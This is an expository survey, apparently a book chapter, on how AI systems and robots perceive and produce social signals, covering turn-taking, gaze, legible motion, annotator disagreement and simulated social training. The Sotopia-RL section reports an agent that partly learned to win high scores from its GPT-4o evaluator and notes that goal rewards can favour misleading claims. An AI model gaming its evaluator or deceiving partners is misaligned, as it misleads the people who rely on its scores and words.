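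The voice carries meaning apart from the words. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) discusses a conversation in which a storyteller says that Vera was on the phone to her mother, ending on a rising pitch. The listener says "mm hm" and the story continues. The storyteller already knew whom Vera was talking to, so she was probably using the rise to invite the listener to show attention rather than to ask a question.

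Silence can carry meaning too. In another example, a caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and answers their own question with "Probably not." According to Levinson and Torreira, gaps of 700 milliseconds (ms) or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome responses, and experiments show that listeners begin to suspect one after about 600 ms. A robot that takes a second to say "yes" may therefore sound reluctant.

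### Cues, signals and joint attention

A social signal is observable behaviour, such as a glance, a gesture or a pause, that carries social meaning. Some researchers reserve "signal" for behaviour that a person wants others to notice, and use "cue" for behaviour that is informative without that intention. If the owner yawns over a book, the yawn is a cue from which the robot can infer tiredness. If the owner catches the robot's eye and yawns theatrically while guests linger in the hall, the yawn is a signal. Grice's photograph and drawing differ in the same way. A robot should usually respond to a signal, but people may find a robot intrusive if it comments on every cue.

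Fiore, Wiltshire and colleagues (2013), in *Toward understanding social cues and signals in human–robot interaction*, define a cue as a behaviour, such as approaching fast, and a signal as what an observer takes that behaviour to mean, such as urgency. By these definitions, a robot can send signals that nobody designed.

Joint attention occurs when two or more agents attend to the same thing and each is aware that the others are doing so. If the owner looks at the coffee jar, then at the robot, then back at the jar, and the robot visibly turns to it, both know that they are attending to the same jar. The owner can then say "that one" and expect the robot to understand. If both only happened to be looking at the jar, they would not yet have joint attention.

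### Detecting, aligning and interpreting

To follow the owner's glance, the robot first has to find it in its camera images. For *GRASP*, Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026) built software that does this for 46,000 video clips of groups of people. One program follows each person through a clip, a second finds faces, and a third estimates the point each person is looking at. They use Google's Gemini model to detect four hand gestures: pointing, showing, giving and reaching.

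The software then aligns these observations across people and over time. It matches each face to a person, so that it doesn't mix up two people who cross paths, and compares where people are looking. Two people looking at each other count as mutual gaze, and several people looking at one target count as joint attention. If one person's gaze moves to what another was looking at, that counts as gaze following. Finally, the software links gaze and gestures that occur at about the same time, such as a pointing hand and the glances it attracts. This definition of joint attention is looser than the one above, because it would include two people watching the same television without noticing each other.

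Channels get harder to align as more are added. In *Agents through the ages*, a survey of socially interactive agents, Withanage Don, André and colleagues (2026) point out that gestures, facial expressions, gaze and posture operate on different timescales. A nod takes a moment, while someone may lean away from a conversation for minutes.

Kim and colleagues tested the last step, interpretation, with about 1,000 questions on who was looking at, gesturing to or responding to whom. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

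| Model | Gaze | Gesture | Gaze and gesture together | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.8 | 67.6 | 44.3 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 60.4 | 39.0 | 43.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.2 | 46.5 | 37.3 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.8 | 59.0 | 40.8 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 48.0 | 64.4 | 45.6 | 52.6 |

All the models scored lower on gaze than on gesture. The training in the last row rewarded the small Qwen model for correct answers and for mentioning the right people in its reasoning. Without the second reward, training raised its overall score only to 44.6%.

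These numbers may be unreliable because software produced most of the labels. Errors in the labels would lower every model's score, and Gemini may have an advantage on gestures because it labelled them. The trained model may also have learned the labelling software's tendencies. On three other tests of social understanding in video, the trained model's scores rose by only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

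A robot can sometimes act sensibly on a poor description of what it sees. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) had a model describe people's behaviour and choose what a robot should do. In 108 cases that depended on gaze, an expert judged 60% of the descriptions correct and 73% or 74% of the actions, depending on the prompt. The actions scored higher partly because the expert accepted probing (testing how a person would react) as correct whenever the scene was ambiguous.

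Predicting what people will do next is harder. In *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026), five people watched recordings of passers-by and judged whether each would go on to interact with a robot. They averaged 0.77 on F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Vision-language models did worse, and the smallest ones scored 0.40 to 0.44. Four people who saw only moving skeletons scored 0.57, better than every model trained on the same skeletons.

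### The Johns Hopkins study

*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), a study from Johns Hopkins University, compared people with more than 350 models using 250 three-second clips of everyday actions. At least ten people rated each clip on features such as the size of the scene, how far apart the people in it were, whether they faced each other, whether they were communicating, and how pleasant the scene was.

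The researchers tested 348 image models, 8 video models and more than 20 language models. The language models couldn't see the clips, so they received one-sentence captions that other people had written. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity for each clip rather than asking it questions. They used 200 clips to fit a linear formula that predicted the human ratings from this activity, then tested the formula on the other 50. A model scores well on "communicating" if its activity contains that information in an easily extracted form.

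Image models best predicted scene size, distance and facing. The best model for every social and action rating was a language model, though most language models still fell short of the agreement among people. On average, language models clearly beat both image and video models at predicting whether people were acting together, but their advantage for "communicating" was not statistically significant. Shuffling the words in the captions had little effect on predictions of most ratings, so individual words seem to have mattered more than sentence structure.

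The study also included brain scans of four people watching the clips. Video models were the best predictors of activity in several regions that process moving and social scenes, and language models did relatively poorly. No model matched both the ratings and the brain responses.

However, the language models had a large advantage because a person had already watched each clip and described its "actions and interactions", which is much of what social perception involves. Their success shows that the captions contained information that was hard to extract from the vision models, but it is little evidence of whether a language model could understand the scene from the video.

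Press coverage made broader claims than the paper. Neuroscience News' *AI Still Falls Short in Understanding Human Social Interactions* said that video models couldn't accurately describe what people were doing, but the researchers didn't ask the models for descriptions. In the same article, Leyla Isik, who led the research, said that AI systems can't yet recognise what people are doing. The study can't support a claim that broad, because it tested mostly older models, such as GPT-2 and the 2018 video model SlowFast, and no current assistants that accept images.

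### Later models on the same and similar clips

Two follow-up studies used the same clips. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (Qin and Isik, 2025) reduced each clip to 12 numbers, which gave the position and facing direction of two people in three dimensions. These numbers predicted the ratings almost as well as the positions of 45 body joints per person. The joint positions predicted "communicating" better than 76% of vision models did, and "facing" better than 99%, though the second result is unsurprising because joint positions nearly determine which way people face. Adding the 12 numbers to the vision models raised the correlation between their predictions and the "communicating" ratings by an average of 0.15, so the models had evidently missed some simple information about where people stood and which way they were turned.

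In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) collected 49,484 human judgments of which of three clips was the odd one out, and tested whether newer video models rated the same clips as similar. The best caption-based model explained 13.4% of the variation in people's judgments, and no vision model did as well before training on them. After that training, the video model V-JEPA 2 reached 17.2%. Because the judgments were not fully consistent, even a perfect model could reach only about 21.3%, so training on a modest amount of human data closed much of the gap.

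A general-purpose assistant did much better on a related task. Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, asked GPT-4.1 to rate 234 film clips on 138 features, from crying to moral righteousness. It saw eight still frames from each clip and a transcript of any speech. On average, its ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the average human rating. A single person's ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the average of the others, and two groups of five people agreed at 0.81. GPT-4.1 was therefore a better guide to the average viewer than one person was, but not as good as five people. (The researchers averaged five runs of the model, which improved its agreement.)

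Agreement ranged from 0.93 for crying to 0.27 for ignoring someone. Ignoring someone means not responding when one could have, which is hard to see in eight stills. GPT-4.1 also did much worse than a single viewer on yelling and whispering, which is understandable because it had no sound.

The film clips were probably easier to read than the Johns Hopkins ones, because they averaged 10.5 seconds instead of three and because actors and directors work to make a scene clear to an audience. GPT-4.1 was also a stronger model than those in the original study, and it rated the clips directly. These differences make it impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the model. Still, the Johns Hopkins result doesn't establish a limit on what AI can perceive.

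Inferring what is in someone's mind from video may be harder for AI models than judging the mood. In *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (2026), three models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.43 with people's ratings of how positive or negative a scene was, but only 0.27 with people's ratings of theory-of-mind content. The models agreed with each other more than with people.

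### Why waiting for silence is too slow

Conversation depends on timing as well as on what people can see. In 1974, the sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson proposed simple rules for turn-taking. Whenever a turn could end, the speaker may choose who goes next, for instance by name or with a look. If the speaker doesn't, the first person to start talking gets the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker may go on.

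People apply these rules quickly. The gap between speakers is typically about 200 ms, but preparing to speak takes much longer. *Breathing for answering* reports that people need 600 to 1,200 ms to begin naming an object in a picture and 1,500 ms to begin a simple sentence about one. They must therefore plan their replies while the other person is still talking and predict when that person will finish.

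Levinson and Torreira calculate how long listeners would take to respond if they waited for silence instead. Some consonants contain silences of up to 180 ms, so a listener needs about 200 ms to recognise that someone has stopped. Choosing between two prepared responses takes another 350 ms, for a total of 550 ms. Yet 70% to 82% of responses come within 500 ms.

Critics have argued that 41% to 45% of the intervals between speakers exceed 200 ms, and that people could be reacting to the silence or to the sound of the words just before it. Levinson and Torreira reject the idea that people are reacting to the silence for most turns, but partly accept that they are reacting to the sound of the last words. In one experiment, Dutch listeners used the rise in pitch on a question's last syllable to tell that the question was over.

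A robot may need less time than a person to choose a reply, but it still has to tell a finished turn from a pause for thought. Silence alone is a poor guide because pauses within a person's turn are on average about 140 ms longer than the gaps between speakers. A robot that replies after a short silence will often interrupt its owner, while waiting long enough to avoid this would make every reply late. It does better to use the words and intonation as well, since someone who stops after "Put the glasses in the" has clearly not finished.

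### Systems that listen while they speak

Many voice assistants alternate between listening and speaking, and reply only after the user's turn ends. A full-duplex system does both at once. It takes in sound in short chunks and decides for each one whether to talk or stay quiet. It can say "mm hm" while the user is still explaining, and stop talking at once if the user says "No, the other ones."

Designers can also add some of this ability to an alternating system. MeLaX, a platform that Withanage Don and colleagues describe, tracks whether its character is speaking, listening or processing, and lets the user interrupt. *HiThink Turn* (2026) adds a separate module that decides when to take or give up the turn, and the complete system responds in an average of 0.625 seconds. Successful decisions took an average of 1.3 seconds when the module could react as soon as an interruption was apparent,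 and 3.4 seconds when it had to wait until it had enough to answer.

*An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes a common test, Full-Duplex-Bench. It measures whether a system takes the turn when the user finishes or interrupts, and waits when the user only pauses. It also tests backchannels, the short responses such as "mm hm" that a listener gives without taking the turn. A later version adds background speech and people who turn to talk to someone else.

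Being quick and being patient pull in opposite directions. *D2* (2026) reports results for two full-duplex systems:

| System | Takes its turn | Delay | Waits through a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-D2 | 99.2% | 0.52 s | 21.3% |
| BayLing-Duplex | 85.7% | 5.57 s | 72.2% |

The first system almost never misses its turn, but it talks over nearly four out of five pauses. The second talks over fewer pauses, but its replies come more than five seconds late.

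Prediction helps machines as it helps people. *TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 systems, and the strongest used voice activity projection, which predicts who will be speaking in the next few moments. That system detected 84.5% of turn endings with a median delay of 368 ms, which is shorter than the 550 ms that Levinson and Torreira calculated for reacting to silence. It also detected 94.5% of interruptions, with a median delay of 994 ms.

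Good timing also depends on the situation. An owner describing a bad day may want longer pauses than one dictating a shopping list. *DuplexGen* (2026) argues that models trained only on conversations between people may learn general timing but miss what people expect in a particular setting.

In a group, the robot also has to work out who is talking and whose turn it is, if anyone's. *SocialOmni* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stopped 200 video clips at a chosen moment and asked models whether a particular person should speak next. The best of 11 models was right 65.5% of the time, compared with 64% for always answering "yes" and 63.5% for a rule that waited for half a second of silence. Models varied more at identifying who was speaking and what they said. The best scored 75%, but nine of the 11 scored below 50%, and guessing would have scored 25%.

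GPT-4o wrote the best replies when it spoke, but it did so at only 30% of the right moments. A test of replies alone would have missed this weakness. The models are now old. The Gemini models also received pictures without sound, so their low scores are weak evidence of what they could do with both.

### Making a robot's intention readable

People also interpret a robot's movements, whether or not its designers planned for it. In 2013, the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. A predictable motion is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, which is usually the most efficient way to reach it. A legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

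Suppose the coffee jar is four steps ahead of the robot and one to the left, and the tea jar is four ahead and one to the right. The robot wants the coffee, and can step forwards, left or right. Going forwards first or left first, it can reach the jar in five steps, so the two routes are equally efficient. The table shows the probability an observer would give to the robot wanting coffee. The probabilities come from the same model of choice as in the cupboard example, with β at 0.69 and both jars equally likely at the start.

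| Steps taken | Forwards first | Left first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

The owner learns nothing from the first route until the last step. On the second route, the owner has a good idea after one step and can say "No, tea" in time. Dragan and colleagues measure legibility in roughly this way:

L = Σ f(t) · P(g | x₁, …, xₜ) / Σ f(t)

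Here g is the robot's real goal, x₁ to xₜ is its motion up to time t, and P is the probability that an observer would assign to that goal. The weight f(t) is larger early on, so a motion scores higher if it reveals the goal sooner. The robot chooses a legible motion by running inverse planning from the observer's perspective, much as the speaker in the rational speech act model chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them.

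Legible motion can be slower. The shortest path for a robot arm is a straight line, but if it reaches straight for one of two neighbouring jars, people can't tell at first which one it is reaching for. A legible reach curves outwards, away from the other jar, and takes longer. Dragan and Srinivasa later found that too much exaggeration makes a motion hard to read, because it departs too far from what people expect.

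How a robot manages its distance from people also affects how they see it. Fiore and colleagues had people walk along a hallway and meet a non-humanoid robot coming the other way. They varied how the robot managed its distance and directed its gaze. The way it managed distance significantly changed how socially present it seemed and what emotions people attributed to it, while gaze had no significant effect. People also attributed more presence and emotion to the robot after repeated meetings, however it managed its distance. These measures don't show whether people could tell where the robot was going, and gaze may matter more on a robot with a recognisable face.

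Withanage Don and colleagues cite other studies in which gaze did matter. Constant eye contact seems unnatural and can reduce rapport, so designers make agents look away at times. Looking away can also suggest that the agent is thinking. Coordinating an agent's gaze with the user's has improved performance on shared tasks.

### Generating speech and gesture together

An agent with a face or hands has to move while it talks, and people notice when its movements don't match its speech. In older systems, a planner specified every gesture, glance and expression along with its timing, and animation software carried out the instructions. Designers could check everything the agent might do, but it failed when users did something the designers hadn't planned for. For safety reasons, UBIDENZ, a German virtual agent that supports people after psychiatric treatment, still used responses selected by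 psychologists.

Newer systems learn from recordings of people, and Withanage Don and colleagues describe how their methods have changed. Early neural networks predicted movement directly from speech, but they often produced an average of many gestures and gave little control over what the gestures meant. Adversarial training makes the results more lifelike by adding a second network that is trained to distinguish generated movement from real movement. Diffusion models start from random noise and refine it step by step into a movement, guided by the speech, the intended emotion or the partner's behaviour. Other models divide movement into reusable units, which a language model can direct more easily.

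Speech synthesis systems can now control emotion and speaking style in fine detail, and some can imitate a voice from a few seconds of recording. If a reply is late, an agent can fill the gap with "uhm", which may seem more natural than silence.

A gesture that looks natural may still fail to communicate. Withanage Don and colleagues warn that adversarial training may favour realistic gestures over ones that suit their purpose, and that diffusion models can be slow and don't automatically adapt to a partner in real time. A model can learn from the rhythm of speech when to move a hand for emphasis, but to point at the right cupboard it also needs the cupboard's location.

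## Why is social skill hard to learn from data?

A machine can learn from recordings how people time their hand movements as they talk, because the movements are visible. But a person has to judge whether two people got on well, and another viewer may disagree. Mathur and colleagues (2024) call this problem ambiguity in constructs. They list it as one of four technical challenges for social AI, along with nuanced signals, multiple perspectives, and agency and adaptation. Later work has reduced some of these challenges more than others.

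### The position of a cup and the rapport between two people

Designers can train software to find a cup by measuring the cup's position and penalising the software for the distance between its estimate and that position. Rapport, the sense of being in harmony with someone, can't be measured this way. Mathur and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Searle, who separates things that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as a person's height, from things that exist because people treat them as real, such as a friendship. Similarly, a rapport score records somebody's judgment.

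Dividing rapport into parts doesn't make it much easier to judge. One theory divides it into mutual attentiveness, positivity and coordination, but someone still has to judge each of these. The people in a conversation may also see their rapport differently from those who label the recording. Lee and colleagues describe the same difference for emotions. They add that a longer list of emotion labels captures finer distinctions but makes annotators disagree more.

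Still, rapport isn't arbitrary. *Artificial Intelligence for a Social World* (Cassell, 2019) describes a method in which ordinary people watch 30 seconds of video and rate the rapport between the two people in it. The raters agree well with each other and with what the participants report, and longer clips don't make them more accurate. A machine can learn such judgments where people mostly agree, but has trouble where they don't.

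### Six annotators against four

Suppose ten annotators watch the owner chat with a neighbour at the door. Six call the exchange warm and four do not. Researchers have usually stored only the majority label, which here is "warm". A model matches this label whether it gives "warm" a probability of 60% or 99%.

Log loss, a common measure of error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to the answer that turned out to be right. Averaged over the ten judgments, it is:

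L = −[0.6 · ln p + 0.4 · ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the model's probability for "warm".

| Probability of "warm" | Loss against the majority label | Average loss against the ten judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The model that gives the majority label 99% is nearly perfect when scored against that label, but when scored against the ten people's answers, it is much worse than a model that gives every label the same probability. Training on majority labels therefore makes a model confident about things on which people disagree. An overconfident robot will also ask too few questions. With the payoffs from the example of the two kinds of glasses, a robot that is 60% sure should ask if the penalty for asking is below 0.8, but one that is 99% sure should ask only if it is below 0.02.

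But log loss mixes the model's errors with the annotators' disagreement. Even a perfect prediction scores 0.67 here, while it would score 0 if all ten annotators agreed. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on predicting disagreement that replaced log loss with measures of distance. One of these adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares for each answer. In the example, the model that predicts 60% scores 0 and the model that predicts 99% scores 0.78.

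### Can models predict who will disagree?

One of the competition's four datasets contains about 7,000 replies that people rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6. In one item, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four observers rated the reply 1, 3, 1 and 2. Teams could predict the spread of ratings or the rating each person gave.

The best system's predictions of individual sarcasm ratings were off by an average of 16% of the scale, compared with 24% for always guessing the most common rating. On a dataset of ironic posts in nine languages, it got 29% of individual judgments wrong, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common judgment, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. The best system showed a language model how each annotator had rated other items. These examples helped a great deal, while details such as age and gender made almost no difference. But every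 annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well a robot could predict the opinions of someone it has just met.

Larger models and more reasoning, which have driven much of the progress in other areas, help less here. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested models on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Larger models tended to predict the majority label better in 26 of 30 set-ups, but they tended to predict how annotators split on contested items better in only 17. On those items, models trained to reason by rewards for verifiably correct answers beat ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. Their estimates of the share of annotators who would say yes were off by an average of 22 to 26 percentage points, depending on the dataset.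 Always answering 50% would have been off by at most 17 points, but that is safe only if every item is known to be contested.

Ni and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning to find out why. In 85% of cases, the reasoning models focused on the written guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary models considered people's different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage this. Reasoning itself is probably not the cause, because asking the ordinary models to think step by step usually improved their predictions. These models are from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Together, the two studies weaken the first challenge somewhat, since disagreement is partly predictable if researchers keep the individual ratings instead of the vote.

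### Small signals and missing ones

Social signals are nuanced, so a slight change in behaviour can greatly change its meaning. A small shift in posture or slight extra emphasis on one word can convey rapport. Several people produce such signals at once, through several channels. General-purpose models have made much more progress in judging the overall impression than in reading the details. As the last section showed, they can now judge the mood of a film scene about as well as a viewer, but still do poorly at identifying who is looking at whom.

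Mathur and colleagues add that much of social perception is noticing what is absent, such as an unsaid word or a withheld glance. Models mostly learn from features present in their data, while people seem to learn from absences too, by comparing what happens with what they expected.

In information theory, an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so less expected events carry more. If the owner says good morning to the robot on 95 days out of 100, a greeting carries 0.07 bits and a silent morning carries 4.3. For a lodger who greets it on five days out of 100, the figures are reversed. The robot's microphone records the same silence from both people, so the robot can tell which silence is unusual only if it has learned what each person normally does.

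Language models have a related weakness in noticing missing text, as the section on asking questions described. *AbsenceBench* suggests that this weakness comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model relates pieces of text to each other, because a gap contains nothing to attend to. Putting a placeholder wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average.

Real interactions don't have placeholders marking what is missing, but a model can list what to look for. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, models that checked clinical notes did not reliably flag notes with omissions more often than complete ones. When a model first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, it caught 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. A robot could similarly list what guests usually do on arrival and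 notice that one of them didn't shake hands. A list would be less useful for noticing that someone pointedly didn't give a compliment, because there are endless things people might have said.

What a speaker leaves out is also hard to label fairly. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) includes an 11-second clip from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, in which Becky tells Rawdon that she has something to sell. The annotators knew from the literary source what she was hiding, so they labelled the clip as selective withholding. The tested models received only the clip, and a model could perceive everything in it and still have no way to detect that anything was missing.

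A partner must also know when to stay silent. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) tested speech models on recordings that sometimes required a response and sometimes required silence. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters stayed silent in at most 22.1% of the cases that required it. One much larger model stayed silent in 83.2% of them, but only because it was silent most of the time, and its overall score was 9.6. Apart from such exceptions, models that understood spoken requests better were also better at recognising when no reply was needed, so this part of the problem may shrink as models improve.

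### The same insult between friends and strangers

The challenge of multiple perspectives is that people in a conversation each bring their own history and role to it, and each person's view changes in response to the others. Cassell gives an example from a study of teenagers who tutored each other in algebra. Teasing and insults were associated with larger learning gains among friends but smaller gains among strangers. With strangers, it was better for the tutor to soften criticism, as in "you kinda might want to add 5 on both sides." The friends had chosen to come together, so other differences between the pairs may have contributed. Still, a model that had learned to treat insults as hostile would misread the friends, and it might not be able to tell from the recording alone that they were friends.

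Later work with teenage tutors found that when friends teased each other and then both smiled, rapport was likely to be high. If the smiles didn't follow, rapport was likely to be low. To use this rule, a machine needs information about the relationship and has to detect when a smile is missing.

Perspectives also vary between societies. Language models know a good deal about average opinion. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models came closer to Americans' average ratings of everyday behaviour than nearly every individual participant did. But a social partner usually has to deal with individuals, whose opinions may differ from the average.

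The average can also hide differences between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 kinds of behaviour, such as laughing, in 10 situations. The models underestimated how much societies differ and got some of the differences wrong.

*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) also found too little variation in models' judgments about how to treat people who break norms. The models were more inclined to step in and punish, while people preferred restraint. A robot with this tendency might correct a dinner guest's manners when everyone else at the table would say nothing. So the models of 2025 and 2026 have weakened this challenge much more where people agree than where they disagree.

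### Feedback that hardly ever comes

The last challenge, agency and adaptation, is that an agent must learn from experience how to reach its own goals. Software learning to find cups receives an exact error after every attempt, but a robot trying to put two guests at ease may get only one raised eyebrow, which lasts a second and means different things in different places. Mathur and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect people to rate an agent regularly, and people may not even know what the agent is trying to achieve.

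Relationships make this harder because they last. If the owner talks to the robot ten times a day for six months and then stops using it, the robot has about 1,800 exchanges and a single outcome. It has to work out which exchanges led the owner to stop, a problem known as credit assignment. Researchers also can't speed up six months with a real person. Mathur and colleagues reviewed the field and found that researchers had concentrated on split-second signals and short encounters, and had paid less attention to interactions that take hours, days or years.

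Cassell describes a five-week study in which children did science tasks with an animated character. One version of the character spoke only standard school English, while the other brainstormed in African American Vernacular English and switched to school English to practise the presentation. Children who worked with the second version used more scientific reasoning, apparently because they felt more rapport with it. A single score after the first session could have missed an effect that depends on a growing relationship.

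An agent can also learn from how a group treats it. In *Reading the Room* (2026), an AI newcomer joins a community of agents that excludes anyone who breaks its norm, for instance by leaving out a smiley face. Some members also have habits that nobody enforces, such as writing in lowercase, which the newcomer should not copy. Children are similarly selective in what they imitate. Performance varied a good deal, even with a frontier-level model and norms this simple.

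### Must a social agent take part?

Bolotta and Dumas (2022), in *Social Neuro AI*, trace these difficulties to the way AI learns. They argue that people develop theory of mind through social interaction rather than being born with it, whereas AI research has treated intelligence as the work of a "solitary thinker" and expected social behaviour to appear as a side effect.

Much of Bolotta and Dumas's evidence comes from animals. Bees land more often on flowers that they have seen other bees prefer, and pigeons that watch another bird push a screen aside to get food learn to push it too. But these animals learned by watching, so the examples show that learning from others is useful, not that the learner must take part in the interaction. Brain studies better support the claim that the learner must take part, since brain activity differs between people who are interacting and people who are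 merely perceiving an interaction. Bolotta and Dumas also cite simulations in which artificial agents coordinated better when they were rewarded for influencing each other's actions or for attending to the same things.

Their main target was agents that learn alone by exploring a world of objects. A language model differs because its training text contains an enormous number of arguments, apologies and jokes. It learns from these records of social life without taking part, at least until developers train it further on people's ratings of its answers.

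The opposing view is that such observation may be enough. The results on American norms are the clearest evidence, and some models have picked up some pragmatic skill from text alone, as described in the section on implied meaning. A machine can also learn to act from recordings. Cassell's group studied hundreds of hours of video and used the patterns to build a virtual algebra tutor that adjusts its teasing, hedging and praise to the current level of rapport. About 60 students had each used one of three versions, and preliminary results suggested that those with the adaptive version learned more.

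In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) accept that models often rely on superficial patterns in text, but they try to fix this with better text examples. They train models on hard cases designed to resist shortcuts, and reward sound reasoning steps as well as correct answers.

Learning from observation has helped least with skills that depend on a live partner. The models in the matching tasks were trained on a great many conversations, yet they still changed their descriptions when a human partner needed them to stay the same. Bolotta and Dumas's argument is most convincing for failures of this kind.

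### Practice with simulated people

Sotopia, a simulated social world that Xuhui Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets language models practise social interaction. According to *SOTOPIA-Ω* (2025), it combines 90 scenarios with 40 characters to make 450 tasks, and the 70 on which GPT-4 did worst form a harder test. Each character has a personality, secrets and a private goal. Two characters talk for up to 20 turns, and another language model then scores how far each one reached its goal, along with six other qualities such as keeping secrets and maintaining the relationship.

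One score for a whole conversation says little about which remarks helped. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, therefore had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and judge the contribution of every utterance. In its simplest form, the reward is:

rₜ = G · Aₜ

G is the score for the conversation, and Aₜ is the share of credit, between 0 and 1, for utterance t. If the conversation scored 9, an utterance with a credit of 0.5 earns a reward of 4.5. Yu and colleagues calculated such rewards for reaching the goal, maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge, and averaged the three. They then trained a second model to predict the reward from the conversation so far, and used its predictions to train the agent, a small Qwen model.

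The trained agent scored 7.81 for reaching its goal when GPT-4o could see how the conversation ended, but 6.69 when GPT-4o could see only what had come before each utterance. The lower score was no better than the 6.76 of an agent that imitated GPT-4o's conversations. Sparse feedback is therefore less of a challenge, since a model can turn one late result into many useful signals. On the harder tasks with GPT-4o as the partner, the small trained agent scored 7.17, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o itself.

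People were less impressed when they scored the conversations.

| How the agent was trained | Score from GPT-4o | Score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π, an earlier method based on imitation | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Rewards for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Rewards for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent learned real social skills and did not just exploit its evaluator. The ranking is the same in both columns, and the gains held with other evaluators and partners. But when people do the scoring, the improvement over Sotopia-π is half as large, and the benefit of adding relationship and knowledge falls from 0.60 points to 0.09. Evidently, some of what the agent learned was how to get high scores from GPT-4o. The goal score carries a further risk because, as Yu and colleagues point out, a misleading claim can help win a negotiation.

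Later projects have tried to improve the reward. *SocialRL* (2026) argues that Sotopia-RL optimises one utterance at a time and so neglects value that builds up over a conversation. *SAVOIR* (2026) divides the credit using Shapley values, a game-theory method that averages what each contribution adds to different combinations of the others. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), one model plays every character and learns from all sides of the conversation.

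*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) removes the judging model and trains on team games in which the rules determine the score. This prevents an agent from learning to flatter a judge, but it limits training to situations with a clear winner, which excludes everyday ones such as a chat with a neighbour.

The partners in this practice are usually language models too. Practicing with them can help an agent make better use of what it knows, but it can't correct a mistaken idea about people that the agent and its partners share. The practice may also be narrow. The same paper on social games cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a small model separately in six kinds of two-party negotiation and coordination, including haggling over prices and scheduling meetings. Training in one kind helped most with others that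 had a similar interaction structure.

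## Does a better theory of mind make a better partner?

Researchers can raise a model's score on false-belief tasks and similar tests by prompting it differently or training it further. The owner of a household robot benefits only if the robot also behaves better, and a higher score doesn't guarantee that.

### What human groups suggest

Studies of human groups give some reason to expect that a better theory of mind would help. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 experiment by David Engel and colleagues, in which groups did better on a broad range of tasks if their members scored higher on a theory-of-mind test, even when the members communicated only by text. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Anita Woolley and colleagues, who found that a group's collective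 intelligence depended more on its members' social sensitivity than on their IQs.

Westby and Riedl (2023), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, studied 29 teams of five people who solved a task by chat. Their measure of each person's theory of mind predicted how well both the person and the team did. The first quarter of a team's messages explained about 8% of the variation in final performance, which is a small share but far more than earlier methods explained.

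These are correlations among people, and people who score well on such a test may also be patient or attentive. If their patience is what helps the group, training a model on the test won't make the model more patient.

A partner also has to act on what it infers. Gong and colleagues describe its job in two steps, which look roughly like this:

z ~ P(z | D, T), then u ~ π(u | D, T, z)

The model infers the person's mental state z from the dialogue D and the task T, then chooses its reply u based on all three. A test in which the model reads a story and picks an answer scores only how well it infers z, which is called literal theory of mind. An interactive evaluation scores how the conversation turns out, which also requires functional theory of mind, the ability to use z in choosing u.

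### Four techniques and nine tasks

Gong and colleagues applied four techniques for improving theory of mind to GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B:

- Foresee and reflect: a prompt tells the model to predict what the user might misunderstand or ask next, and to allow for it in the reply.
- Perspective-taking: a prompt tells the model to estimate what the user knows and wants before answering.
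- Supervised fine-tuning: the model trains on stories about who knows what, together with the correct answers.
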